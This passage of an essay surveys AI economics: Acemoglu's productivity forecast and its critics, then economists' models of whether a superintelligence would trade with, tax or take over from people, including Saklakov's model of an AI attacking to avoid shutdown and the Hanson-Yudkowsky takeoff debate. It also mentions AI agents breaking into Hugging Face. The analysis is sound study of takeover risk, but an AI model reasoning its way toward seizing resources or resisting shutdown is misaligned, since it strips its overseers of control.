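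0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the first draft, in which the ceiling was 0.71%. Acemoglu considers even the lower figure too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check. A doctor deciding whether to treat an odd set of symptoms may never find out whether she chose correctly, which leaves AI less to learn from. If about a quarter of the tasks are hard in this way, and AI saves only a quarter as much labor on them, the gain falls to about 0.53%. He expects GDP to rise more than productivity, by 1% to 1.5% over the decade, because firms will also invest in new equipment.

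### Changing one assumption at a time

Because Acemoglu multiplies his inputs, doubling any one of them doubles the result. The table shows the effect of raising each input to 50% in turn while keeping the others the same.

| Input | Acemoglu's figure | Raised to | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | | 0.66% |
| Tasks AI can help with | 20% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
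| Labor saved on each | 27% | 50% | 1.2% |
| All three together | | 50% each | 6.7% |

Changing any one input doesn't make the forecast large. Even if AI could help with every task in the economy, the total gain would be only 3.3% if the other inputs stayed the same. But three moderate changes together multiply the gain by ten, to about 0.65% a year, so an optimist doesn't need to assume anything extreme about any one input. The inputs are also likely to rise together, because a better model can do more kinds of work, saves more time on each and is worth using in more places.

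The 23% is the input with the weakest support. A bakery that wants computer vision has to pay for cameras and custom software, but it can use a language model for a monthly subscription fee. Acemoglu now defends the figure with history instead, saying in the July 2026 essay that Huxiu translated that he expected about a quarter of the possible automation to happen within ten years because electricity, computers and computer vision had all spread slowly.

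The calculation covers savings on work people already do, but not new kinds of products and tasks, or faster science. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes through the four ways Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity. Economists had a similar argument about railroads. In 1964 Robert Fogel compared the cost of shipping goods by rail with the cost by wagon and canal, and concluded that without railroads the American economy of 1890 would have been less than 5% smaller. Later studies that counted the factories and towns made possible by cheap transport found a much larger effect.

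*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan 2026) reviews the forecasts and attributes their differences to assumptions like these, including how much AI will speed up invention. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk posted on LessWrong, the speaker took Acemoglu's low forecast to mean that he "thinks AI is essentially BS". That is unfair, since a technology can be impressive and still take a long time to change how millions of firms work.

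### Why he thinks large gains need AGI

The calculation gives a very large number only if one assumes that AI can cheaply do most tasks, including those that depend on judgment and on dealing with people. Such a system would be AGI or close to it, which is why Acemoglu says that AGI is "really relevant for these productivity projections" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

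In that June 2026 interview, he doubted that AGI was near. He said that current models can't read a room or make unexpected connections between fields, and that they fail where human judgment is most valuable. In the July essay, he added that people learn differently from machines. A child forms a guess from a few examples, tries it out and watches more experienced people. Models learn from enormous amounts of data and, in his view, can't yet learn on the job through trial and error or from the people around them.

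Acemoglu also concludes from his own experience with speech recognition that a breakthrough does little for the economy until somebody builds good products with it. In 1997 he had repetitive strain injuries in both arms and began dictating to Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which got about 95% of words right and seemed like magic. Its maker was then sold to a Belgian firm that soon went bankrupt amid fraud, and later owners concentrated on doctors and businesses. Acemoglu says that dictation on a personal computer is only slightly better today than it was in 2000.

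His other conclusion concerns what he calls the last mile. A recent version of Dragon advertised 99% accuracy, but a hundred-word email dictated with that accuracy has a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake, so the user still has to read it through. AI agents have the same problem. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a fifty-step job without error only about 61% of the time.

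This is a good explanation of why impressive demonstrations often lead to disappointing products. But the same arithmetic implies that the remaining improvement in reliability can come quickly. If the agent improves from 99% to 99.9% per step, its success rate on the fifty-step job rises from 61% to 95%. And the story of Dragon's owners explains why consumers waited rather than what the technology could do. In July Acemoglu told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that AI agents might shorten the wait by helping to build the missing applications within two or three years, which would be "a game-changer", though he expected progress to be slower.

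### The evidence in late 2026

Acemoglu acknowledges that AI's abilities have grown much faster than he expected. One of the better tests of those abilities is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

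An AI agent that succeeds only 41% of the time can still be worth using. Suppose a company pays a freelancer $600 for a project. An agent can attempt it for $30, and an employee spends $120 worth of time checking the result. If the agent fails, the company hires the freelancer. The average cost of trying the agent first is $735 at a 2.5% success rate, $504 at 41%, and $210 at 90%. It saves money once the agent succeeds more than a quarter of the time. The share of tasks worth automating, which Acemoglu put at 23%, can therefore rise suddenly when models pass such a threshold.

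Software has changed most. By late 2026, leading agents often completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Google DeepMind said in October that although AI wrote most of its production code, a human had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Acemoglu would see that human work as an example of the last mile.

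The effects are smaller outside software. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in August that he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed. In October the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that call center employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. That is a slow decline for work so well suited to chatbots.

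The broader studies have mixed results. In one study in Ruan's review, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that Danish workers adopted chatbots quickly, with little effect on their pay or hours. Another study in the review found that AI adoption reduced employment in American local labor markets. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. If employers adjust by hiring fewer beginners, total employment will barely change at first. Acemoglu calls Brynjolfsson the main scholar showing potential job losses from AI.

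In his July essay, Acemoglu says that AI has yet to show up in productivity statistics and that several studies found no significant gain at most firms using it. This evidence supports him against people who say the boom has already arrived, but it can't yet distinguish his forecast from a moderately optimistic one, because productivity growth varies a great deal from year to year. If its standard deviation is one percentage point, a lasting increase of half a point would take about sixteen years to stand out clearly from ordinary variation.

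So far, Acemoglu has been wrong about the models and largely right about how slowly firms would adopt them. When Cowen asked whether he would revise his estimates, he said he would raise them "a little bit, but not radically". Such a small increase is hard to justify from his own formula, because better models raise every input at once. Slow adoption is a reason to expect the gains later, but if the eventual gains are much larger, even a quarter of them would exceed his forecast.

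### Why small gains can be bad for workers

Acemoglu's two main claims about AI are that it will do little for the economy and that workers should fear it. He reconciles them by arguing, in work with Pascual Restrepo, that workers have most to fear from machines that are barely better than they are.

Automation reduces demand for people's work by taking over some of their tasks. But it also makes goods cheaper, so customers have more money to spend, some of it on things that people still make. If workers receive 60% of an economy's income and machines take over one in twenty of their tasks, the workers' share falls to 57% in the simplest version of the task model. Total wages then fall unless the change makes the economy at least about 5% larger. Growth of 10% would raise wages by 4.5%, while growth of 1%, roughly what Acemoglu expects from AI, would lower them by 4%.

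Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines of this kind "so-so technologies". Self-checkout is an example, because the store saves a little on cashiers and the customers do the scanning. The wage figures above overstate what Acemoglu's forecast implies, since AI would assist people without replacing them in some of the 4.6% of tasks. But they show why he doesn't find a small forecast reassuring.

He argues that the creation of new tasks protected workers in the past. He told Cowen that 40% to 50% of the work Americans do today is connected with tasks that are new since the war. When car makers in Japan, South Korea and to some extent Germany brought in robots, they redesigned jobs to give workers new tasks. American companies did far less of this. He and Restrepo found that wages fell in the parts of the United States where robots arrived fastest.

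Cowen disagreed, saying that automation has created the link between mass production and shared prosperity, and that new tasks usually come from machines too. He cited a recent study of France in which automation did not reduce labor's share of income. In the United States, he said, that share has fallen only from 62% to 60% once stock given to employees is counted. Acemoglu replied that national figures mix automation with everything else in an economy, and that studies of particular firms and industries consistently find a lower labor share. Both can be right, because automation can hurt welders in Michigan while the country as a whole gets richer. A fall of two percentage points is no tragedy for the country, but it is about $600 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion.

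Acemoglu worries about inequality partly because of what it might do to politics. In June he said that if 30% or 40% of new graduates couldn't find jobs, history suggests there would be revolutions. In August he said that liberal democracy could not survive if 50% to 70% of people were jobless and without hope. Both warnings are about what would happen if his forecast were wrong, since a country that automates 5% of its tasks in ten years won't have 50% unemployment.

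He also worries about who will own the technology. Cowen pointed out that companies can use open models, which were perhaps nine months behind the best private ones. He expected the benefits to go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics. Acemoglu gave that outcome about a 30% chance, though he said he was "just making it up", and Cowen asked why it wasn't 95%. Acemoglu's best reply was that investors are valuing AI companies as if a few winners will take most of the market. But the investors may be mistaken, and he admitted that he goes back and forth on the question.

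### Worker-centered AI

Acemoglu's remedy is AI that makes people better at their jobs. In a February 2026 paper, discussed in Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro worker* (2026), he, David Autor and Simon Johnson define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". Such a tool might help a nurse or an electrician handle problems that now require a specialist, or show a teacher which students are likely to struggle with a lesson. In MIT's *AI agents are not your coworkers*, Acemoglu calls selling agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition".

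He doesn't think the market will produce enough of these tools. According to Me, Myself, and AI's *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), he believes current incentives push companies toward automation and centralization. His July essay proposes four policies.

- Tax labor and capital at the same rate, so that the tax system stops favoring machines over workers.
- Pay for demonstration projects that show what worker-centered AI can do.
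- Tax digital advertising, to weaken the large companies that depend on it.
- Create markets for high-quality data, so that experts have a reason to produce it and AI companies have to pay for it.

When Cowen asked how a regulator would decide which AI is pro-worker, Acemoglu said he had never wanted a regulator to decide that. He wants to change the aims of engineers and entrepreneurs, with public policy in a supporting role. This avoids an unworkable bureaucracy, but it means the plan depends on persuasion. *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, defends Acemoglu but still calls his proposals too vague.

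A harder problem is that the same tool can help one worker and replace another. Software that lets a nurse do part of a doctor's job helps nurses but may hurt doctors. The benefit may also be temporary. For some years after computers overtook the best human chess players, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then the programs improved until the person could add nothing. If AI keeps getting better at office work, a tool that helps workers today could do the whole job in a few years. Worker-centered AI makes the most sense if Acemoglu is right that human and machine intelligence will remain very different.

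Acemoglu also doubts the popular idea that everyone will become a manager of AI agents. In a panel discussion, *Who will actually thrive in the hybrid A.I. human work force*, he said it was not realistic to expect 100 million Americans to work that way.

### Cowen's view of jobs

Cowen expects AI to change most jobs but not to cause mass unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports a speech in which Cowen forecast that AI would raise American economic growth from 2% to 2.5% a year. He said that government, universities, health care and nonprofits make up 40% to 50% of the economy and will adapt very slowly. Over ten years, the extra half point would make the economy about 5% larger than it would otherwise have been. That gain is several times Acemoglu's estimate, but Cowen's growth rate is far below the 20% or 40% a year that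 some people in Silicon Valley predict.

Slow sectors can't fully explain such a modest figure. If half the economy kept growing at 2% and AI raised growth in the other half to 20%, total growth would start at 11%. Cowen must also be assuming that AI will raise growth in the fast half to much less than 20%, or that the slow half will hold the fast half back. Either way, his forecast, like Acemoglu's, includes no sudden jump in what AI can do for the economy.

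The two disagree more about who will suffer. Acemoglu worries most about workers with little power, while Cowen thinks the losers will be Manhattan lawyers, consultants and finance partners who spent decades collecting elite credentials. Cowen expects people who show initiative to do well, including immigrants and workers in poor countries. He also expects charm and physical presence to count for more, and has moved two-thirds of his working time toward mentoring, public speaking and other activities that involve people. He thinks people feel a loss of status more strongly than a gain, so the change "will feel bad for a while" even if most people end up better off.

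Cowen offered no data for this in the speech. The decline in jobs for young workers fits part of his account, because it affects office occupations more than trades. But a 23-year-old who can't get a first job has not lost an elite position, and is closer to the workers Acemoglu worries about.

### The Economist's attack

On August 17, 2026, The Economist published "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing", which attacked Acemoglu's research on institutions, his history of technology and his views on AI. Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) called the article exceptionally critical and said it had started a great debate. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’* reported that the magazine quoted an anonymous economist who said Acemoglu builds models to promote "previously tried and failed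 populist policies".

Most of this is unrelated to AI. One long-running dispute is about the death rates of European settlers, which Acemoglu and his coauthors used in 2001 as evidence that institutions make countries rich. Mindel (2026), in *Extraordinary Machine*, defends him against the magazine but agrees that those data are poor. Bad data about colonial Africa would not make the 2024 forecast wrong, and an anonymous remark about someone's motives is not evidence.

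The criticism of the forecast is more serious. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, objected to it, and Acemoglu conceded that he had missed "agentic AI". This is a large omission because the experiments he relied on measured how much a chatbot speeds up a person who is still doing the work. When an agent does the whole job and the person only checks it, the labor saved can be far more than 27%.

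Acemoglu called the article a "hit piece" and asked the magazine for space to reply. His answer on the substance is the one he had given Cowen a month earlier. He stands by the method and by his complaint that the industry publishes "crazy estimates", but he would change the numbers. This is a reasonable defense of the method, since anyone who uses the task model has to state their assumptions, and an optimist can use it as easily as a pessimist. But most people remember the 0.66% rather than the method, and he says he would no longer write that figure.

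### Small average gains and rare catastrophes

A forecast of productivity is very weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, because the two depend on different things. The United States spent about $2 billion building the first atomic bombs, less than 1% of one year's output. An economist could have correctly predicted in 1945 that nuclear weapons would do nothing for productivity, but that prediction would not have helped anyone estimate the risk of nuclear war.

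The most likely outcome can also be small even when an extreme one is quite possible. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI raises GDP by 1% over ten years, and a 5% chance that it becomes AGI and triples GDP. The most likely gain is 1%, but the average gain is about 11%. If AGI then had a 50% chance of permanently taking control from people, the existential risk would be 2.5%, while the most likely GDP gain would still be 1%.

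The forecast is indirectly connected to existential risk, because if AGI is far away, so are both enormous growth and a takeover by superintelligent machines. But Acemoglu's number is low because he assumed that AI would do only a limited range of tasks, so citing it as evidence that AGI is distant would be circular. His reasons for doubting AGI have to be judged separately from the forecast, and the jump in the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41% in about a year weakens them.

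The evidence favors Acemoglu most on slow adoption, but slow adoption offers only partial protection against disaster. Productivity rises as millions of firms reorganize their work, which takes years, whereas a disaster might need only one company running one very capable system. AI agents broke into Hugging Face while most businesses were still working out what to use AI for. Slow adoption still helps, because a system that has escaped its makers' control can do less harm if people have not yet put AI in charge of power grids, factories and weapons.

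## The argument that a superintelligence would trade with people or hold itself back

A few economists grant nearly everything that Cowen and Acemoglu doubt. They assume that someone builds a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants as many resources as it can get. Then they ask what it would gain by harming people, given how people and other machines would respond. This is equilibrium reasoning, like Cowen's challenge to bet on doom, but about the machine's choices rather than investors' choices. Neither Cowen's 2023 essay nor Acemoglu's productivity forecast depends on this argument.

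### Gans's paper-clip model

In a 2017 blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, Joshua Gans, who debated Acemoglu in 2026, explained why Bostrom's story of the paper-clip machine worried him as an economist. Economists know how hard it is to make one party serve another's interests. Any engineer might switch on the wrong machine, so if the story is right, disaster is only a matter of time.

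Ordinary economic models assume that people trade because they can't take things by force. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) instead uses a "jungle" model, in which the stronger party takes whatever the weaker one has. A machine that starts out weak has to spend resources to gain power. Suppose ten people each hold 10 tons of metal, and the machine must use 4 tons to become stronger than each of them in turn. Once it has enough metal to start, perhaps through trade or persuasion, it gains a net 6 tons from each person and continues until it has taken everybody's metal.

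Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specializes in power. That second AI would be stronger than the paper-clip machine and have a different goal, so it would keep all the metal, and a machine that could have made 1,000 paper clips would make none. A superintelligence would foresee this and never switch the power-seeking AI on. It would still build AIs to research better ways of making paper clips, since they couldn't take anything from it, and those AIs would have the same reason not to build a power-seeking AI. All these machines would have to get their resources through voluntary trade, and people would be no worse off.

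Gans summarized the idea in *AI and the paperclip problem*, a version for general readers: "Our control problem is the AI's control problem too."

Gans considers two ways the AI might avoid this problem. First, it might program the stronger AI to hand over whatever it seized and then shut down. Gans answers that the stronger AI could never be certain it had finished, so it would go on gathering power in case it needed more. Second, the AI might improve itself directly while keeping its original goal. The argument fails if this is possible, and Gans says his paper can't settle whether it is. He describes his work as "not so much a call for complacency" as a list of conditions that would be reassuring if true.

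The argument's conditions now look doubtful. A copy of the paper-clip machine would have the same goal, so a thousand copies could gain power together without the conflict of interest that the argument depends on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did the hacking themselves instead of building something stronger to do it. The model also includes only one AI. If there were several, one that held back might lose to less restrained rivals. AI companies already face that pressure from each other, and they keep building more capable systems.

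### Thompson's four games

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first posted in 2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, considers a harder case than Gans's. He assumes that the superintelligence can control any AI it builds, gives no weight to human welfare, and wants zinc, which people own. For each of four situations, he asks whether it would buy the zinc or steal it.

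In the first, people can punish theft, for example by cutting off the machine's electricity. The machine buys zinc rather than stealing it if the punishment would be worse for it than paying and people would really carry it out. They won't when punishing the machine would harm them more than the theft did, so some theft continues, as some shoplifting does.

The second machine is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. A machine that cares enough about future zinc therefore takes only part of what people have, so that they stay.

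In the third situation, there is nowhere to go. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why a warlord might prefer taxing villages to looting them. A bandit passing through takes everything, but one who plans to stay leaves the farmers enough to plant next year's crop. Similarly, a machine might get 100 tons of zinc this year by taking everything, but only 10 in each later year because people would have less reason to produce it. If taxing people would bring 40 tons every year, the machine will tax them as long as it values a ton next year at least two-thirds as much as a ton today. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a proposal from some safety researchers to build AIs that care only about the short term, because a powerful one would have less reason to leave people anything.

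The fourth machine gets only one chance to take from people, so it has no future taxes to protect. People can respond by producing just enough to live on, because nobody can steal zinc that is still in the ground. To get more, the machine has to pay in advance. The idea comes from Peter Leeson's research on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

Thompson concludes that a superintelligence would plunder people totally only if they can't punish it, they can't leave, and it doesn't care enough about the future. But even without total plunder, it would be an existential catastrophe for people to be taxed forever by a machine they could neither resist nor escape. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to slavery. A patient owner would give its slaves food, health care and education if that increased what it could extract from them.

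The result depends most on how much is produced after the machine takes everything. In the example, production falls to 10 tons a year because the machine needs people to mine the zinc. If robots could mine 60 tons a year from the same land, seizing it would bring more than the 40 tons from taxes every year, so even a very patient machine would gain by seizing it. A threat to stop work would also have little effect, because the machine wouldn't need the work. Thompson suggests that if a machine were indifferent to what people own, they could bribe it to limit the damage it does, but they would need something it wanted.

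### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Thompson thinks people would stay useful because of comparative advantage, a principle usually credited to the English economist David Ricardo. It explains why two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. The table shows what an AI and a person could each do in a day spent entirely on one job.

| | Energy collected | Reports checked |
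|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 units | 1,000 |
| Person | 1 unit | 2 |

The AI gives up 1 unit of energy it could have collected for each report it checks, while a person gives up only half a unit. Both gain if the AI collects energy and gives the person between half a unit and 1 unit for each report the person checks. A person who could collect 1 unit a day alone can then earn nearly 2.

Noah Smith uses this principle to argue that people will still find work in a world of very capable AI. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that for many jobs, an AI could finish the work in less time than it takes to explain it to a person. In the table, if explaining a report takes the AI half as long as checking it, the most it would offer falls to half a unit, which leaves no gain from trade. The reply adds that the jobs people can do might change too quickly for them to keep up.

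Even without these problems, the wage may be too low to live on. If a day's work earns 2 units of energy and a day's food costs 3, the worker starves, even though trade has doubled her income. Food might have cost only half a unit before AI companies outbid farmers for land and power and drove up the price. As *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* explains, comparative advantage determines who should do which job to produce the most in total, but it doesn't ensure that everyone gets enough.

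Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he accepts Ricardo's arithmetic on comparative advantage and works through an example with hot dogs and buns, but points out that it assumes everyone's labor continues to exist. Horses could still pull carts after people had cars, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960.

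In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages could fall this way. In their model, machines take over simpler tasks before complex ones. Wages rise at first because machines make the remaining human work more valuable, but they collapse once automation passes a certain point. This can happen while some tasks still require people. By then there are more than enough workers for those tasks, so an extra worker earns only what an extra machine would.

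The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok gives the best answer to the comparison with horses. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, he argues that AI is a much less perfect substitute for people than cars were for horses, and that people will own the AIs and spend some of the gains on things other people make, though he admits that high wages aren't guaranteed. His point about ownership is the stronger one. Unlike a horse, the worker who earns 2 units a day can own shares in an energy company, and if she receives 1 unit from them, she can buy her food. But the shares are worth something to her only if whoever has the power to take them respects her right to them.

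### Why trade needs secure property

Comparative advantage describes what parties can gain by trading, but a strong enough party can also take what it wants. Suppose trading with a country would bring a superintelligence 10 units of energy, while seizing the country's land and other resources would bring 100. If the AI lost 30 units to damage and effort in seizing them, it would still net 70, more than it would get by trading. If it lost 95, it would net only 5 and do better by trading. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, to whom Native Americans' labor wasn't necessarily worth more than their land. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that an AI would trade with people who already had some guarantee of their safety, but that trade wouldn't make anyone else safer.

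An economist can reply that conflict is wasteful. Suppose an AI would win a war over 100 units of resources but lose 30 of them in the fighting. It should accept any deal that leaves it with at least 70, so people could keep up to 30 without a fight. This is a good reason to expect bargaining, but people can keep at most what the AI would lose by defeating them. That loss shrinks as the AI becomes stronger. If it falls to 1, people can keep at most 1, and the AI may demand a new deal whenever its position improves.

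People might also shut the AI down, which gives it another reason to attack. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, describes an AI that earns one unit of reward per period, with a 1% chance each period that people will shut it down permanently. If it values each period 1% less than the one before, obeying people is worth about 50 units to it. Taking control is worth 99 units minus the cost of the takeover, so the AI attacks if that cost is below about 49. A very impatient AI, which values each period half as much as the one before, would leave people alone even if the cost were zero.

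Patience protects people in Thompson's model but endangers them in Saklakov's. People in Thompson's harder games produce zinc but can't hurt the machine, while those in Saklakov's model can turn the machine off but produce nothing of value to it. Real people would be both useful and threatening, and the balance would change as AI improved.

Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it succeeded only half the time, and the AI got nothing when it failed, attacking would be worth at most 49.5 units, slightly less than obeying. The case for expecting restraint is therefore much stronger if the AI might lose than if it is certain to win.

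Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law people and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by destroying or disempowering the other, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. They propose to make peace worth more to both sides by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. Many small trades would then give an AI something to lose by attacking, and people a reason not to attack first. This is one of the better answers to Yudkowsky because it doesn't require the AI to care about anybody.

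Relying on the law requires someone to enforce it against an AI that may be stronger than any government. AIs might enforce it themselves, since each would want protection from the others, but they could protect one another's property without protecting ours. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for recognizing each other's claims in Africa and paid little attention to the claims of Africans.

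### How cheaply an AI could spare people

Some people argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has far more resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send it, but that doesn't mean he would. Offering him a cookie he values at $77 wouldn't work either, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

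In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares adds two reasons a superintelligence might have for killing people. A capable enough AI could use the matter in human bodies to build a better trading partner. People who have built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a dangerous rival to the first.

Paul Christiano, who is worried about losing control of AI, replied below the post that Soares had given no numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. With so little at stake, he argued, even a slight preference for keeping people alive would save them, though a slight dislike of them could be enough for the AI to kill them. Humanity would happily spend a trillionth of its resources, about $100 a year, on many things it hardly cares about. Christiano put the chance that an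 AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, not 99%. His reply is the best reason to doubt that a takeover must end in extinction, but it depends on what the AI happens to want, not on anything people could sell it. He also considers a takeover a disaster even if everyone lives.

Christiano thinks people are most likely to die in a conflict between AIs. An AI that gets a few days ahead of its rivals might win a much larger share of everything, so it could strip the Earth for resources without waiting for what people would produce next year. Rivals make people safer in Thompson's second game because they compete for workers who can leave, but rivals that were fighting each other for control and had no use for workers would make people less safe.

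The economists' argument is most convincing while AIs depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. An AI that killed the people who did this work would soon stop running, however little it cared about them. That protection lasts until machines can do the work themselves, and many companies are trying to build such machines.

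## The case for gradual change and against a sudden takeover

How long machines will need people depends on how fast the machines improve and whether one gets far ahead of the rest. Robin Hanson, who like Cowen teaches economics at George Mason University, debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly makes itself more capable.

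Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and to probably arrive within a century. They disagreed about the chance that a single AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, suddenly and without warning. Hanson put that chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

### UberTool and the computer mouse

Hanson asks the reader to imagine a venture capitalist reviewing a business plan from a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. The company plans to keep the best ones to itself, use them to speed up its own toolmakers, and stay hidden until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Most investors would need a lot of convincing, and Hanson asks why the same plan should be more believable when the toolmaker is an AI.

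The closest thing to UberTool that Hanson knew of was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had the right idea, a skilled team and a head start of many years, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson explains this by arguing that a useful tool takes a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users, so a team working alone doesn't have enough of them.

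He also listed conditions that affect how far ahead the winner of a technological race finishes. The lead tends to be large if success depends on a few crucial choices or if early wins make later ones easier, and small if competitors can copy each other or need each other's products. The earliest form of life on Earth seems to have wiped out every alternative, but farming and industry left much more room for latecomers. Hanson thinks this is mainly because information now leaks more easily.

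Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart baffling. He argued that the mouse helped people work but didn't give them better brains. Evolution produced the brain, and people used their brains to develop science, but they have never used science to redesign the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving its own ability to make improvements. He compared this to a wheelbarrow that moves faster the farther someone has pushed it. Such an AI would either be too weak to improve itself much or become far more capable very quickly.

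Hanson replied that economists who study growth know many loops of this kind. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed each other up and hold each other back, and the usual result is steady exponential growth. Anyone can get explosive growth on paper by picking two factors that help each other and leaving out diminishing returns. He also estimated that Yudkowsky's AI would have to double its capability about sixty times in roughly a week to go from below the level of one person to above that of several billion, with capability measured by something like economic output.

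Yudkowsky answered that his argument didn't depend on a takeoff within a week, and that one lasting two years would still support it. He said that after some years of slower progress, a hundredfold to millionfold increase might be enough for the AI to develop advanced nanotechnology. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that organizations had kept secrets for two years before.

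By then they were partly arguing about secrecy, which growth economics barely covers. Hanson's measure is also too strict. The Bolsheviks seized power in 1917 without outproducing the rest of Russia, and an AI might need only the right weapons or passwords.

### How the two forecasts have aged

The two men debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterward. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how "chunky" the undiscovered insights about thinking are. If one insight could make an AI much better at finding the next, the team that had it might get far ahead of everyone else. He thought such insights were rare, and expected superintelligence to get its abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing power. Econlib (2013) expressed agreement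 that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but surprise that Hanson took the idea of superintelligence seriously.

Hanson was largely right about where AI's abilities would come from. Today's models learn from enormous amounts of text. According to an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, the effective computing power used to train AI grows about tenfold a year, with more and better chips contributing a factor of four and better algorithms a factor of 2.5. But Hanson also expected people to copy human brains into computers before they could build AI directly, and that now looks wrong.

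In 2019 he told AI Impacts that he might change his mind if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system. One candidate is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in a 2017 paper. It was a big insight, but Google published it, so every competitor could use it. Such an insight gives its discoverer a lasting lead only if the discoverer can keep it secret.

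AI companies now resemble UberTool more than Engelbart's laboratory did. Their systems write most of the companies' code, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). But the companies also sell those systems to the public, and Cowen estimated that the best open models were only about nine months behind the best private ones. So far, the industry looks more like Hanson's prediction than Yudkowsky's.

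### Doubling times from the Stone Age onward

None of this means Hanson believes in slow change. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he used estimates of total world output over the past two million years. In his preferred model, output grew at a steady rate within each of three eras and much faster in each new one. For the time before humans, he used the growth of the largest animal brains instead of output.

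| What was growing | Time to double | Speedup over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If the next speedup in growth is like a past one, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At one doubling every two weeks, output would grow 67 million-fold in a year. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expected the shift to happen within a century or so and take less than five years.

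This is a bold forecast from three past jumps, one of which compares output with brain size. The 6.3-year doubling time is the model's estimate of where industrial growth is heading, while the actual economy was doubling about every fifteen years. Another version of the model, which fits the data almost as well, gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. In the 2008 debate, Hanson himself put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

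The forecast also makes a takeover harder to rule out. If capability doubles every fifteen years, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival is about 2% more capable. If it doubles every two weeks, six months is 13 doublings, and the leader is more than 8,000 times as capable. Competitors could keep up only by copying new ideas within days or weeks. Hanson's confidence that nobody would take over therefore depends less on the pace of growth than on whether secrets keep leaking to competitors as growth speeds up.

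### Why unlimited progress in half the tasks only doubles output

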